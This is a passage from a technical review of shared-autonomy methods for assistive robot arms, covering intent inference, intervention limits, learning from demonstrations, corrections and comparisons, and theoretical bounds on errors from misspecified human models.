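BRACE's average share of control rose from 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 as the goal became clear. Participants gave it the best overall ratings, but the interface also showed them the goal BRACE had inferred and how much it was helping. Farhadi and colleagues credit this display for much of the satisfaction, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the sharing rule.

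The other tests used simulated operators. In one, a robot arm had to place a cube in one of three similar bins while avoiding obstacles. BRACE succeeded in 86% of attempts, the reinforcement learning method in 74% and the diffusion-based method in 68%.

BRACE also needs an expert policy, a separate controller that supplies the motion to blend with the operator's. When the researchers weakened this controller until it succeeded only 63.1% of the time on its own, BRACE still succeeded 90.5% of the time. They caution that BRACE can't make up for a fundamentally flawed expert policy.

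Neither 2026 evaluation included an operator who wanted a goal that was not on the robot's list, although entropy is least reliable in that case. With the spoon between the cups, a probability of 99.9% for A gives an entropy close to zero, so the robot takes almost full control. A robot could calculate both measures, using entropy to decide between known goals and β to check whether at least one fits.

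### Help without a guess about the goal

The deep reinforcement learning method in Farhadi and colleagues' comparison can work without a list of goals or a model of how people choose commands. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the operator's command as another sensor reading. A neural network takes in this reading and the robot's state, and learns the Q-value of every action the robot could take.

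The robot needs rewards from two sources to learn. Engineers write a general part that applies whatever the goal is, such as a penalty for crashing. The operator supplies the rest, perhaps by pressing a button after each attempt to show whether it succeeded. If the joystick is mounted backwards, the robot can learn from these button presses that attempts usually succeed when it responds to a push to the right by moving the arm left.

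A robot that always took the action with the highest Q-value might ignore the operator for long stretches. The operator would then no longer see what their own commands do and couldn't correct them. Reddy and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the action closest to the command among those that are good enough:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'}\; d(a', u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,u,a') \ge q_{\min}$$

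Here $d$ measures how far an action is from the operator's command $u$, and a tolerance setting determines the threshold $q_{\min}$. Suppose an operator pushes left and a glass is in the way. Going left has a value of 2, going up and left 9, and going straight up 10. With a threshold of 8, the arm goes up and left. With a threshold of 10, it goes straight up, and with a threshold of 1, it goes left and hits the glass.

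Learning from scratch would take far more attempts than most people would tolerate, so the robot can practise the general part in simulation first. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated pilots, with 12 people playing Lunar Lander and with four people flying a real quadrotor. Human pilots succeeded substantially more often and had fewer catastrophic failures with the assistance. The quadrotor test was a pilot study, and the researchers describe the whole paper as a proof of concept.

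### A price on every intervention

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, objected that the tolerance setting means little to the person choosing it. They proposed limiting how often the robot overrides the operator. In one version the robot has a fixed budget of interventions for each attempt, and in another it pays a penalty, λ, each time it intervenes. The right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, so a third version adjusts λ during training to approach a target rate of intervention, $c$:

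$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,(c - I)$$

$I$ is 1 if the robot has just intervened and 0 if it hasn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10%, an intervention raises the penalty nine times as much as a step without one lowers it, so the penalty stays level on average only if the robot intervenes in one step out of ten.

Tan and colleagues tested these versions in Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros., using only simulated players. The fixed penalty worked best. In Super Mario Bros., the robot came close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of the actions of a player who made random mistakes. The budget worked very badly for a Lunar Lander player who often repeated their previous action, because these games lasted longer and used up the budget.

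The self-adjusting penalty did not meet its target. The robot tended to intervene often whatever the setting, and Tan and colleagues concede that the method doesn't suit people who want very little help. They nevertheless present a 10% target as a way for users to say they don't want to lose control more than a tenth of the time.

Counting interventions is also a rough way to measure how much control a person loses, because a slight correction counts as much as a complete reversal. A real robot arm with a strict limit on interventions could use them up just before a collision and be unable to prevent it.

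### Borrowing skill from a trained policy

Several newer methods push the operator's commands toward a policy already trained on recordings of skilled behaviour. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of work that began with *To the Noise and Back* (2023), which uses a diffusion model. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic actions by removing the noise in steps. The robot adds noise to the operator's command, then uses the model to remove it, which moves the command toward what a skilled operator might have done. Adding more noise gives the model more influence and preserves less of the original command.

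Zhou and colleagues use a ready-made model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Whenever the operator isn't steering, the model has full control. When the operator does steer, the robot combines the two motions in one of three ways: it can let the operator take over completely, average the two motions, or set the model's share by how well they agree:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

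In this formula θ is the angle between the two commands. The model has 99.8% of the control when they point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposed. A robot using this rule takes more control the more closely the commands agree, without inferring the person's intent.

Fourteen non-disabled people tested the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup:

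| Method | Success in simulation | Success with real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal average | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Share set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Operator takes over | 65.5% | 77.4% |

With the real arm, all three ways of sharing control did significantly better than the operator alone, and people steered for less than half the time. In simulation, only sharing by agreement did significantly better than the operator alone. One simulated task required a sustained movement that opposed the model's, which explains why averaging didn't help there.

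The results show that a policy that usually fails on its own can still be useful to someone who corrects it. They are weaker evidence about inferring what people want, because the researchers assigned the tasks. A man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms also tried the system and preferred to steer without it.

The main objection to all these methods is that they impose a standard of good behaviour that the operator may not share. Suppose an operator takes a full glass on a long detour around a laptop. A policy trained on people who went straight across the table would pull the glass back toward the laptop. Reddy and colleagues' method could make the same mistake if the engineers' reward favoured short paths, because the detour might fall below the threshold. These methods have no explicit human model, but they still depend on the assumption that operators want what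 the reward or the recorded experts favour, and depart from it only by mistake.

The operator's feedback partly answers this objection. If the operator presses the button only when satisfied, the robot can learn that detours are acceptable. But a single button press after a meal doesn't show which movements the operator disliked. *SAPS* receives no such feedback, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when the model is wrong with high confidence. If the model steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, blending their commands may send the arm into the obstacle.

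Letting the operator take full control avoids that problem, since any deliberate push overrides the model. But the robot has to distinguish deliberate pushes from accidental ones. In *SAPS*, any command above a threshold of 0.001 counts as deliberate, so a trembling hand resting on the joystick could keep the model switched off. A higher threshold would filter out the tremor, but also the commands of an operator who can push only weakly.

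## Whether error depends on how the robot asks for input

A tremor that spoils an operator's joystick commands may not affect their choice between two recorded motions. Researchers who fit a single β to each operator treat inconsistency as a property of the person. Others think it depends largely on how the person gives the robot information. If they are right, a robot that receives unreliable commands might gain more from asking for a different kind of input than from a better model of the operator.

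The noisy-rational formula applies to every channel, because giving any kind of input amounts to choosing from a set of options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback this way, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. The options differ between channels, and so does the skill needed to choose well:

| Channel | What the person chooses | How it goes wrong |
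|---|---|---|
| Steering commands | One of the few commands available in the current mode | Slips, confusion about the controls, commands that fit several goals |
| Full demonstrations | Every action from start to finish | Lack of skill, too many things to attend to at once |
| Physical corrections | When, where and how hard to push the arm | Side effects of the push, late reactions |
| Choices between two motions | One of the two | Motions that are almost equally good, differences the person overlooks |

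Steering commands often give the robot little information. When they are also sparse, the arm's motion becomes jagged and the person's goal is harder to infer from it, as Gopinath and Argall explain in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020). Choosing between two motions gives the robot at most one bit of information per answer. A good demonstration can give it far more, if the person is able to produce one.

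### A separate β for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether a robot should fit separate values of β to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. For an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's planned path and chooses where it should end. The task was to cross a grid of 100 coloured squares, and the robot had to learn how much reward the person attached to each of the four colours. The study did not cover pushes on an arm or steering in shared control.

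The researchers fitted β by having a real or simulated person give feedback for a reward function the robot already knew, then choosing the value that made this feedback most probable. In the simulations, the robot saw five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then five more for an unknown one. The researchers measured how much reward the robot would lose by acting on what it had learned, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than moving at random.

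When the simulated people chose noisily, fitting β worked about as well as knowing its true value. Fixing β at 1 worked much worse when people were less reliable than that value implies, but it did little harm when they were more reliable.

Three short proofs help to explain the difference. If a person always makes the best choice, the true reward function explains their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. A higher β also makes the robot more confident in its conclusions. And if the person's choice is worth $\Delta$ less than the best one, the robot's probability for that choice under the true reward function, $r^*$, has an upper limit:

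$$P(\text{choice} \mid r^{*}, \beta) \;\le\; e^{-\beta\Delta}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, the limit is 37% at β = 0.5, 14% at β = 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at β = 5. At a high β, one clumsy demonstration can therefore lead the robot to nearly rule out what the person wants, if another reward function explains the demonstration better.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. But their measure of lost reward doesn't include how a low β delays the robot's help in shared control.

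Fitting β also helped with some simulated people whose errors were systematic. When people were short-sighted and also judged an experience by its best moment, fitting β instead of setting it to 1 cut the loss from their demonstrations from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a robot that knew their exact biases. But fitting β did not help with optimistic people, and it helped little when short-sighted people gave emergency stops instead of demonstrations. The same bias can therefore matter more for one kind of input than for another.

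The most informative channel also depended on β. The robot learned most from demonstrations when people were reliable and from comparisons when they were unreliable, even when β was the same for both channels. Someone giving a demonstration chooses from a huge number of possible paths, many of which reveal little about their preferences, and an unreliable person often picks one of these. In a comparison, the robot can leave the uninformative paths out. A common procedure is to start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons, but these simulations suggest that this is a poor choice for someone who demonstrates badly.

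Seven people aged 21 to 58 then did the task themselves. The researchers told them the rewards for each colour, so the right answers were known. Each person gave 25 demonstrations followed by 25 comparisons, covering five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

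Fitting β instead of setting it to 1 significantly improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not what it learned from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001).

These results suggest that error depends more on the channel than on the person, since the same people with the same reward functions were reliable in one channel and unreliable in the other. But the researchers built that difference into the task, so the study shows that the channel can matter a great deal, but not how much it usually does. People also had 25 rounds of practice with the grid before the first comparison. Because almost everyone did well on the comparisons, the study can't show whether people who are unusually bad at one channel tend to be bad at the other.

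Jain's comparison of joystick and sip-and-puff users is weaker evidence for the channel, because different people used the two devices.

### What a push changes by accident

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying their coffee too high can push the arm down. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance and return to their planned path when it ends. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead treats the push as evidence about the person's reward function, a weighted sum of features such as the cup's height and tilt.

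The robot bends its planned path, $\xi_r$, in the direction of the push to estimate the path that the person wanted, $\xi_h$. It then adjusts the feature weights, θ, according to the difference between the two paths:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the value of each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

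A push on a seven-jointed arm rarely changes only one thing. Pushing the arm down may also turn its wrist and tilt the cup. Suppose the push lowers the height feature by 0.4 and raises the tilt feature by 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The robot reduces the weight on height by 0.2, as the person wanted, but also raises the weight on tilt by 0.1. It then carries the cup at an angle until the person pushes again to correct it. The person knew what they wanted, but much of the error came from how the arm's joints move together.

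In 2018, Bajcsy, Losey and their co-authors proposed that the robot learn about one feature at a time. The robot assumes that each push has a single purpose and adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, it learns to carry the cup lower and does not change the weight on tilt. If the tilt is also wrong, the person can correct it with another push.

The rule fails when the side effect is larger than the intended change. If the same push had changed the tilt by 0.5, the robot would have learned only the mistake, whereas with the original rule it would also have learned something about height.

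Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tended to pull the robot's arm toward their own body while lowering it. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it adjusted all the weights at once, and 3.56 when it adjusted one at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules gave identical results.

Twelve people then taught a real seven-jointed arm to carry a cup. Only the height was wrong in one task, while both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong in the other. The one-feature rule learned weights significantly closer to the intended ones when both were wrong (p < 0.0001), but the overall difference was not significant when only the height was wrong. The one-feature rule was better at keeping the cup at the right angle, but it learned the height less accurately.

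The researchers had told participants how each version of the robot learned, so people may have deliberately given each push a single purpose. If so, some of the improvement came from better pushes rather than better interpretation by the robot. That would still be useful in a home, where someone can explain the rule to the operator, but it would show that instructions can change the error rate of an input channel.

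Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead interprets several pushes as a connected series, and notes that shared-control systems also usually ignore the connections between commands. With this approach, a push that tilts the cup and another that levels it a second later might count as one correction to the height.

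### What the timing of a correction reveals

When a person chooses to step in also gives the robot information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, using 876 corrections from an earlier experiment in which 120 people supervised a seven-jointed arm as it picked up and placed objects.

They turned each correction into a set of preferences. After the person steps in, the robot assumes that they prefer each point on the corrected path to the corresponding point on the path it had planned. For the period before the correction, it assumes that its behaviour was getting steadily worse, so the person preferred each moment to the next. Neither assumption requires the best possible correction, so a clumsy one is still informative if it improves on what the arm was about to do.

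The two sources were useful for different purposes. In preliminary tests, preferences from after the intervention were better for inferring the goal, with an average error of 0.07 rather than 0.16, on a scale where zero is perfect. Preferences from before the intervention were better for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds rather than 1.18. A model that used both sources did about as well on each task as the better source alone, but not significantly better.

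Its accuracy did not fall significantly on people whose corrections were not in its training data. This suggests that people correct a robot in broadly similar ways, at least on this task, which is some evidence that the channel matters. The result doesn't rule out large errors for a few unusual people.

The assumption about timing also depends on people reacting promptly. Suppose the arm passes too close to a glass, and the person manages to stop it only after it has moved safely away. The robot would learn that the safe part of the motion was worse than the near miss. Slow reactions are likely among people with motor impairments. Wang and Fitzgerald tested their models only on recorded data, so their results don't show whether a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections.

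### Questions that people can answer reliably

People's choices between two motions become unreliable when the motions are almost equally good. Bıyık and co-authors addressed this in 2019 by having the robot choose questions by information gain, which takes the reliability of the answer into account. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same measure. The expected gain from an answer $q$, when the robot is unsure of the reward weights $w$, is

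$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, measured in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain it would still be if it knew what the person wanted, because people sometimes choose the worse motion. A good question has a large first term and a small second term.

Suppose a robot is learning how far from a laptop it should carry an operator's glass. The operator's preferred distance is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 cm, each centimetre away from it costs 0.1 in reward, and β is 1. The robot considers two questions:

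- **24 cm or 26 cm?** If people always answered correctly, this would split the four possibilities in half and give a full bit. But the options differ in reward by only 0.2, so the operator picks the better one just 55% of the time. The expected gain is 0.007 bits.
- **Directly over the laptop or 30 cm away?** A perfect answer would give only 0.81 bits, because three of the four possibilities favour 30 cm. But the options differ in reward by at least 1, so the operator picks the better one between 73% and 95% of the time. The expected gain is 0.29 bits.

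The second question is about 40 times as informative as the first, although the first would be more informative if people answered perfectly. A choice between 10 cm and 40 cm would be more informative than either, at 0.44 bits, because it splits the possibilities evenly and its options are far apart.

The robot can find these questions only if its β is about right for this channel. If it assumed a β of 100, it would expect nearly perfect answers and prefer to ask about 24 and 26 cm. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulations. When comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations, the robot benefited most from using the correct β values to decide what to ask for. When it overestimated every β and demonstrations were the most reliable channel, using the correct values to interpret the feedback mattered more.

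### Asking about what the teaching left unclear

Merker and colleagues consider people who, when demonstrating how to carry a mug, pay attention to a laptop but not to how close the mug comes to somebody sitting nearby. They attribute this to people being unable to attend to every feature at once. On this view, inconsistent distances from the person show only that demonstrating demands too much attention, not that the operator is careless or has no preference.

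The robot uses the variation between demonstrations to find features that the person controlled poorly, and a language model to find features irrelevant to the task. It then keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the poorly demonstrated ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have a weight close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly demonstrated features, so the information-gain rule tends to select questions about them. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on when answering.

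In simulations of a seven-jointed arm carrying objects, this method did up to 30.8% better than standard question selection when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, better targeting and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

The human study matters because the simulated people attended only to the features that the robot named. A real operator who is told to think about the distance to a person may still reject a motion because it passes over the laptop. The robot would then misinterpret the answer, because its model gives the laptop no influence on that choice. The robot can also waste a question by classifying an irrelevant feature as poorly demonstrated, or classify a feature that matters as irrelevant and may then never ask about it.

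### Making the next command more revealing

In shared control, stopping to ask questions interrupts the task. Gopinath and Argall's system instead chooses the control mode in which the operator's next command will reveal most about the goal. This changes what the command will do without moving the arm, and the operator still decides which way to steer.

For each direction the operator could move the arm, the system simulates a short movement and calculates how the goal probabilities would change. It then multiplies the probability of the most likely goal, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the sum of the differences between all pairs of probabilities. Suppose two cups each have a probability of 50%. If moving forward would leave them equal, the gap is zero, so the product is zero. If moving left would change the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8,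 or about 0.58. The system adds a measure of how quickly the probabilities would separate over a longer movement, then selects the mode with the highest total.

In a pilot study with eight people, the system significantly reduced button presses and helped more with limited interfaces and complex tasks. People varied widely in how often they asked for its help, but most requests came early in the movement, when the goal was least clear.

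This is good evidence that some ambiguity comes from the control mode rather than the operator. But a mode that reveals what the operator wants is useful only if they can control the robot well in it. The highest-scoring mode might rely on pushing a joystick fully to the right, which some operators can't do. The scores don't include a separate error rate for each mode, so the system could direct operators toward their least reliable commands.

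### Simulated teachers with scripted mistakes

Many studies of imperfect teaching simulate people so that researchers know the true preferences and can calculate how accurately the robot learned them. For example, in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users who labelled the movements of walking robots as good or bad. For each label, the program picked one of five kinds of error: random choice, short-sightedness, a plain mistake, a skipped answer or a tie. The errors changed 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another. Their method, which groups users with similar preferences and learns one reward function for each group, remained effective in both.

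Such a test shows whether an algorithm can tolerate a certain amount of error, but it leaves out much of what makes human error difficult to handle. Kim and colleagues sampled the kind of error separately for each label, so no simulated user was consistently short-sighted, as a real person may be. The simulated users also had fixed preferences and gave only one kind of feedback. They could not get tired, learn from watching the robot, or be good at judging a movement but bad at demonstrating it. Kim and colleagues plan to test real preferences and physical robots.

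Scripted errors are especially unhelpful for determining whether error depends on the person or the channel. If a researcher gives simulated demonstrations a β of 0.1 and simulated comparisons a β of 10, the channel will matter because the researcher chose those values.

### Testing the same people in every channel

To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same people, with the same preferences, on the same task, using every input method on several days. Each participant would steer the arm, demonstrate the whole motion, push the arm to correct it, and choose between recorded motions. The order would have to vary so that practice didn't favour one method. Some participants would need to have motor impairments, since the difference in reliability between steering and choosing may be largest for them.

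For part of each session, the researchers would assign everyone the same preferences, such as keeping the cup level and 20 cm from the laptop, so that they could identify errors with certainty. For the rest of the session, people would follow their own preferences. The researchers would repeat some questions from earlier days to check whether those preferences had changed.

The researchers couldn't compare the fitted β values directly, because β in Ghosal and colleagues' study applies to single actions in demonstrations but to whole paths in comparisons. A fairer measure is how much reward the robot loses when it acts on what it learned from each channel. They would also have to record the direction of the errors, which neither β nor the lost reward measures.

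Suppose the robot loses 10% of the possible reward when it learns from either of two operators' choices, and 40% when it learns from their steering. That would suggest the error depends on the channel. If it lost 10% with one operator and 40% with the other in every channel, the error would depend more on the person. If one operator were better at steering and the other at choosing, the robot would have to calibrate each channel separately for each person. If the losses varied as much between Monday and Thursday as they did between channels, even that calibration would soon be out of date.

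## What a wrong model of the operator costs

Every robot that infers intent relies on a partly wrong model of its operator, because the model leaves out many of the reasons the person errs and may stop fitting them within days. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think the robot's conclusions improve steadily as its model does, so any improvement is worth having. Others have proved that a very small error in the model can lead to a very large error in what the robot learns.

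### Three different costs

A robot with a wrong human model may misjudge the operator's reward function, give bad help now, or behave badly later in a new setting. These problems don't always occur together. For example, the operator who clears a table plans only three moves ahead. After three trips to the near bin, a robot using the noisy-rational model assigned a 99.6% probability to the far bin being worth nothing to this person, although the far bin was worth 3 and the near bin only 1.

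That is a serious error about the reward function, but it does no harm while the operator is steering toward the near bin, because the robot helps the arm get there. It does harm later if somebody moves the arm next to the far bin and has the robot finish the job alone. The robot then carries every object back to the near bin, and the operator gets a reward of 1 per object instead of 3.

A robot can also help badly when its error is only temporary. After the operator's hand slips once, a robot with β = 1 needs only a few correct pushes to identify the right cup, but by then it may have started moving toward the wrong one. Some errors about rewards do no harm. For example, a robot that estimates both bins at twice their real value will still choose correctly between them.

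### When inferring is worse than guessing

Chan and colleagues measured the first of these effects with simulated people because a researcher can't give a real person a bias of a chosen kind and strength. They also couldn't have checked the robot's answer for a real person, because nobody has independent access to a person's true reward function.

The experiment used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led at random to one of two states. Three of the states carried a reward, each with four possible values, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with one of these reward functions acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The robot then applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of the errors came from approximation.

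The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the robot gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. A robot that ignores the person and treats all 64 reward functions as equally likely scores ln 64, or 4.16.

When the robot treated biased people as noisily rational, with β fixed at 10, it did far worse than with the correct model. Sometimes it would have done better to skip inference and keep its starting probabilities. This can happen in the two-bin example, where the robot starts with a 50% probability that the far bin is worth 3, a log loss of 0.69. After three trips to the near bin, the probability is 0.4% and the log loss is 5.4, and the loss rises with every further trip.

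The result probably overstates the harm to an operator. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate the average, whereas the harm from choosing the wrong bin is at most the difference in value between the two bins. Fixing β may also have added to the loss by treating people as more reliable than they were. Ghosal and colleagues later found, again in simulation, that fitting β removed most of the damage for one combination of biases, though not for optimism.

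A roughly correct model recovered much of the loss. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a robot that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, such as a short planning horizon for steep discounting. In the bin example, the near bin is two moves away and the far bin six, so a robot that assumes any horizon from two to five moves makes the same predictions as one that knows the true horizon of three. If the robot instead assumes that rewards lose half their value with each move of delay, it values the far bin at 0.09 and the near one at 0.5, so it also expects the operator to go to the near bin.

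Each simulated person had only one bias, though. Real operators probably have several, and the robot would have to find out which ones before a rough model could help.

### Errors that reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that a robot with the correct human model can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. They explain this with mutual information, the same quantity as the information gain that helps a robot choose its questions. Here it measures how much the robot's uncertainty about the reward function θ falls when it learns the person's whole policy.

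Suppose one command brings the operator a drink worth θ and the other does nothing. A perfectly rational operator always gives the first command, whether θ is 1 or 3, so the robot learns nothing about how much they want the drink. A noisily rational operator with β = 1 gives the first command 73% of the time when θ is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3, so the robot can infer how strong the preference is from how often they slip. Chan and colleagues prove that in problems like this one, the robot can identify θ completely from the noisy policy, however many values θ could have, but can learn nothing about it from the rational policy.

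The proof assumes that the robot knows the policy exactly. If the robot has to estimate the policy from single commands, it needs about 100 of them on average to favour θ = 3 over θ = 2 by 20 to 1. It also has to know β, the steadiness of the operator's hand, to work out from their slips how much they want a drink (θ), because an operator with θ = 2 and β = 1 slips exactly as often as one with θ = 1 and β = 2.

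In the 20 random problems, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which 30 steps of behaviour revealed more than rational behaviour did. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by a setting of the illusion-of-control model that describes the opposite bias, in which people think their actions have less influence than they do. The researchers compared each bias at its best strength, so the results don't show that a bias usually helps.

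They found the same effect in a driving simulation. The driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up speed. The robot knew how many steps ahead the driver planned, and had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. In a separate test, a second inference method estimated the weights on all the driver's aims, and a car then drove according to that estimate:

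| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A similarity of 1 means the estimated weights are in the right proportions. The best possible drive has a return of 1, and driving straight at constant speed has a return of 0.

With four equally likely weights, a robot that learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The driver who planned seven steps ahead therefore revealed almost nothing, merging between the two cars however much speed mattered. The more short-sighted drivers did the same when speed mattered little, but when it mattered a lot they left the road to overtake the front car. The log losses are very close to what such a split would produce, which is 0.693 if two weights lead to each manoeuvre and 0.824 if one weight leads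 to one manoeuvre and three lead to the other.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. This would be hard to justify in shared control, because the operator would have to steer worse while they need the arm to work.

The last two columns of the table measure the accuracy of the robot's estimate and the quality of the driving separately. With the seven-step driver, the robot got the weights badly wrong and still achieved a return of 0.856. With the three-step driver, its estimate was almost perfect, but the return was lower than with the five-step driver. These figures are only an illustration, because each row uses a single true reward function and the researchers started the search for the weights at the correct answer. They do suggest that measuring how accurately a robot estimates the reward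 is a poor substitute for measuring how well it helps.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan studied how error in the human model affects error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the operator's real policy and the assumed one, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

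Their first theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded commands. In every such case, one can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose commands lead the robot to infer a reward that is wrong by a large part of the possible range.

In their example, a person makes a single choice on a scale from 0 to 1, such as how far to tilt a joystick. A person with θ near 1 prefers high positions, and one with θ near 0 prefers low ones. The robot sees one command, at position 1, and infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0. The person is noisily rational, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a position within a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that the person still hardly ever chooses a position inside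 it, which keeps the divergence small.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because their quirk would have to match the recorded data exactly. Real operators have their quirks before any data is recorded. The proof requires continuous actions, so it applies to a joystick but not to a sip-and-puff straw that recognises only four kinds of breath.

### A reassuring bound and its size

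Their second theorem rules out such quirks by assuming strong log-concavity. For any command, plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter. The assumption is that the curve is a single hill, or one side of a hill, and bends downward everywhere by at least some amount $c$. As a cup becomes more valuable to the operator, a given push may become more likely or less likely, but it can't become less likely and then more likely again. Under this assumption,

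$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the operator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the robot's model of it. Halving the model's divergence halves the largest possible reward error.

With plenty of data, the robot chooses $\tilde\theta$ because, under its model, that value explains the commands at least as well as $\theta^*$ does. The average log-likelihood of the commands curves downward by at least $c$, so the squared distance between the two values is at most $2/c$ times the difference in their average log-likelihoods. That difference can't exceed the divergence, because no model predicts the operator's commands better on average than the operator's own policy does.

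The bound is weakest for the most reliable operators, because $c$ is small for them. If the operator has two commands and follows the noisy-rational model, $c$ can't be larger than $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better command. For an operator with β = 1 who is right 99% of the time, this limit is about 0.01, so the bound multiplies the divergence by at least about 200.

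Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They report that many natural biases still satisfied the assumption in their experiments.

To use the bound, one has to know how large the divergence is. For an operator with false beliefs about the machine, Hong and colleagues prove that

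$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between the believed and the assumed probabilities of an action's outcomes. Suppose there are four actions, the maximum reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and $\Delta_P$ is 0.1, as when someone believes a grasp works 85% of the time but it works 80% of the time. The bound is then 2 × 4 × 1 ÷ 0.01 × 0.1 = 80.

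A bound of 80 is useless because the divergence could not exceed about 21 even if the model were completely wrong. With these rewards, the noisy-rational formula never gives any command a probability much below $e^{-21}$. The bound guarantees a divergence of no more than 0.1 only if the beliefs match to within 0.000125. The real divergence for a five-point misjudgement may well be tiny, but the bound can't establish that.

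### Ten people and a copy of their behaviour

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. Hong and colleagues first simulated people on three grids, each with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava to avoid. The robot had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, and others were too impatient. The reward error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences never produced large errors. The same was true in Lunar Lander, where the simulated players misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning the game, and the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad.

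To test closer to real behaviour, the researchers collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people, including members of their own laboratory, and trained one neural network to imitate all ten. Like them, the network didn't compensate enough for gravity, and it often crashed the lander before moving it far enough sideways to reach the pad.

This network then served as the true person. The robot's model of that person started as a near-optimal player, and the researchers improved it by having it act like the network more and more of the time. The reward error fell smoothly as the model improved.

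This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The model improved until it was exactly right, which never happens when researchers try to model a real operator. Combining ten people into one network also removes the individual differences that a personal model is supposed to capture. The robot had to infer only one number, from 32 possible positions of the pad, so it had few ways to go badly wrong.

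### Why other proofs are bleaker

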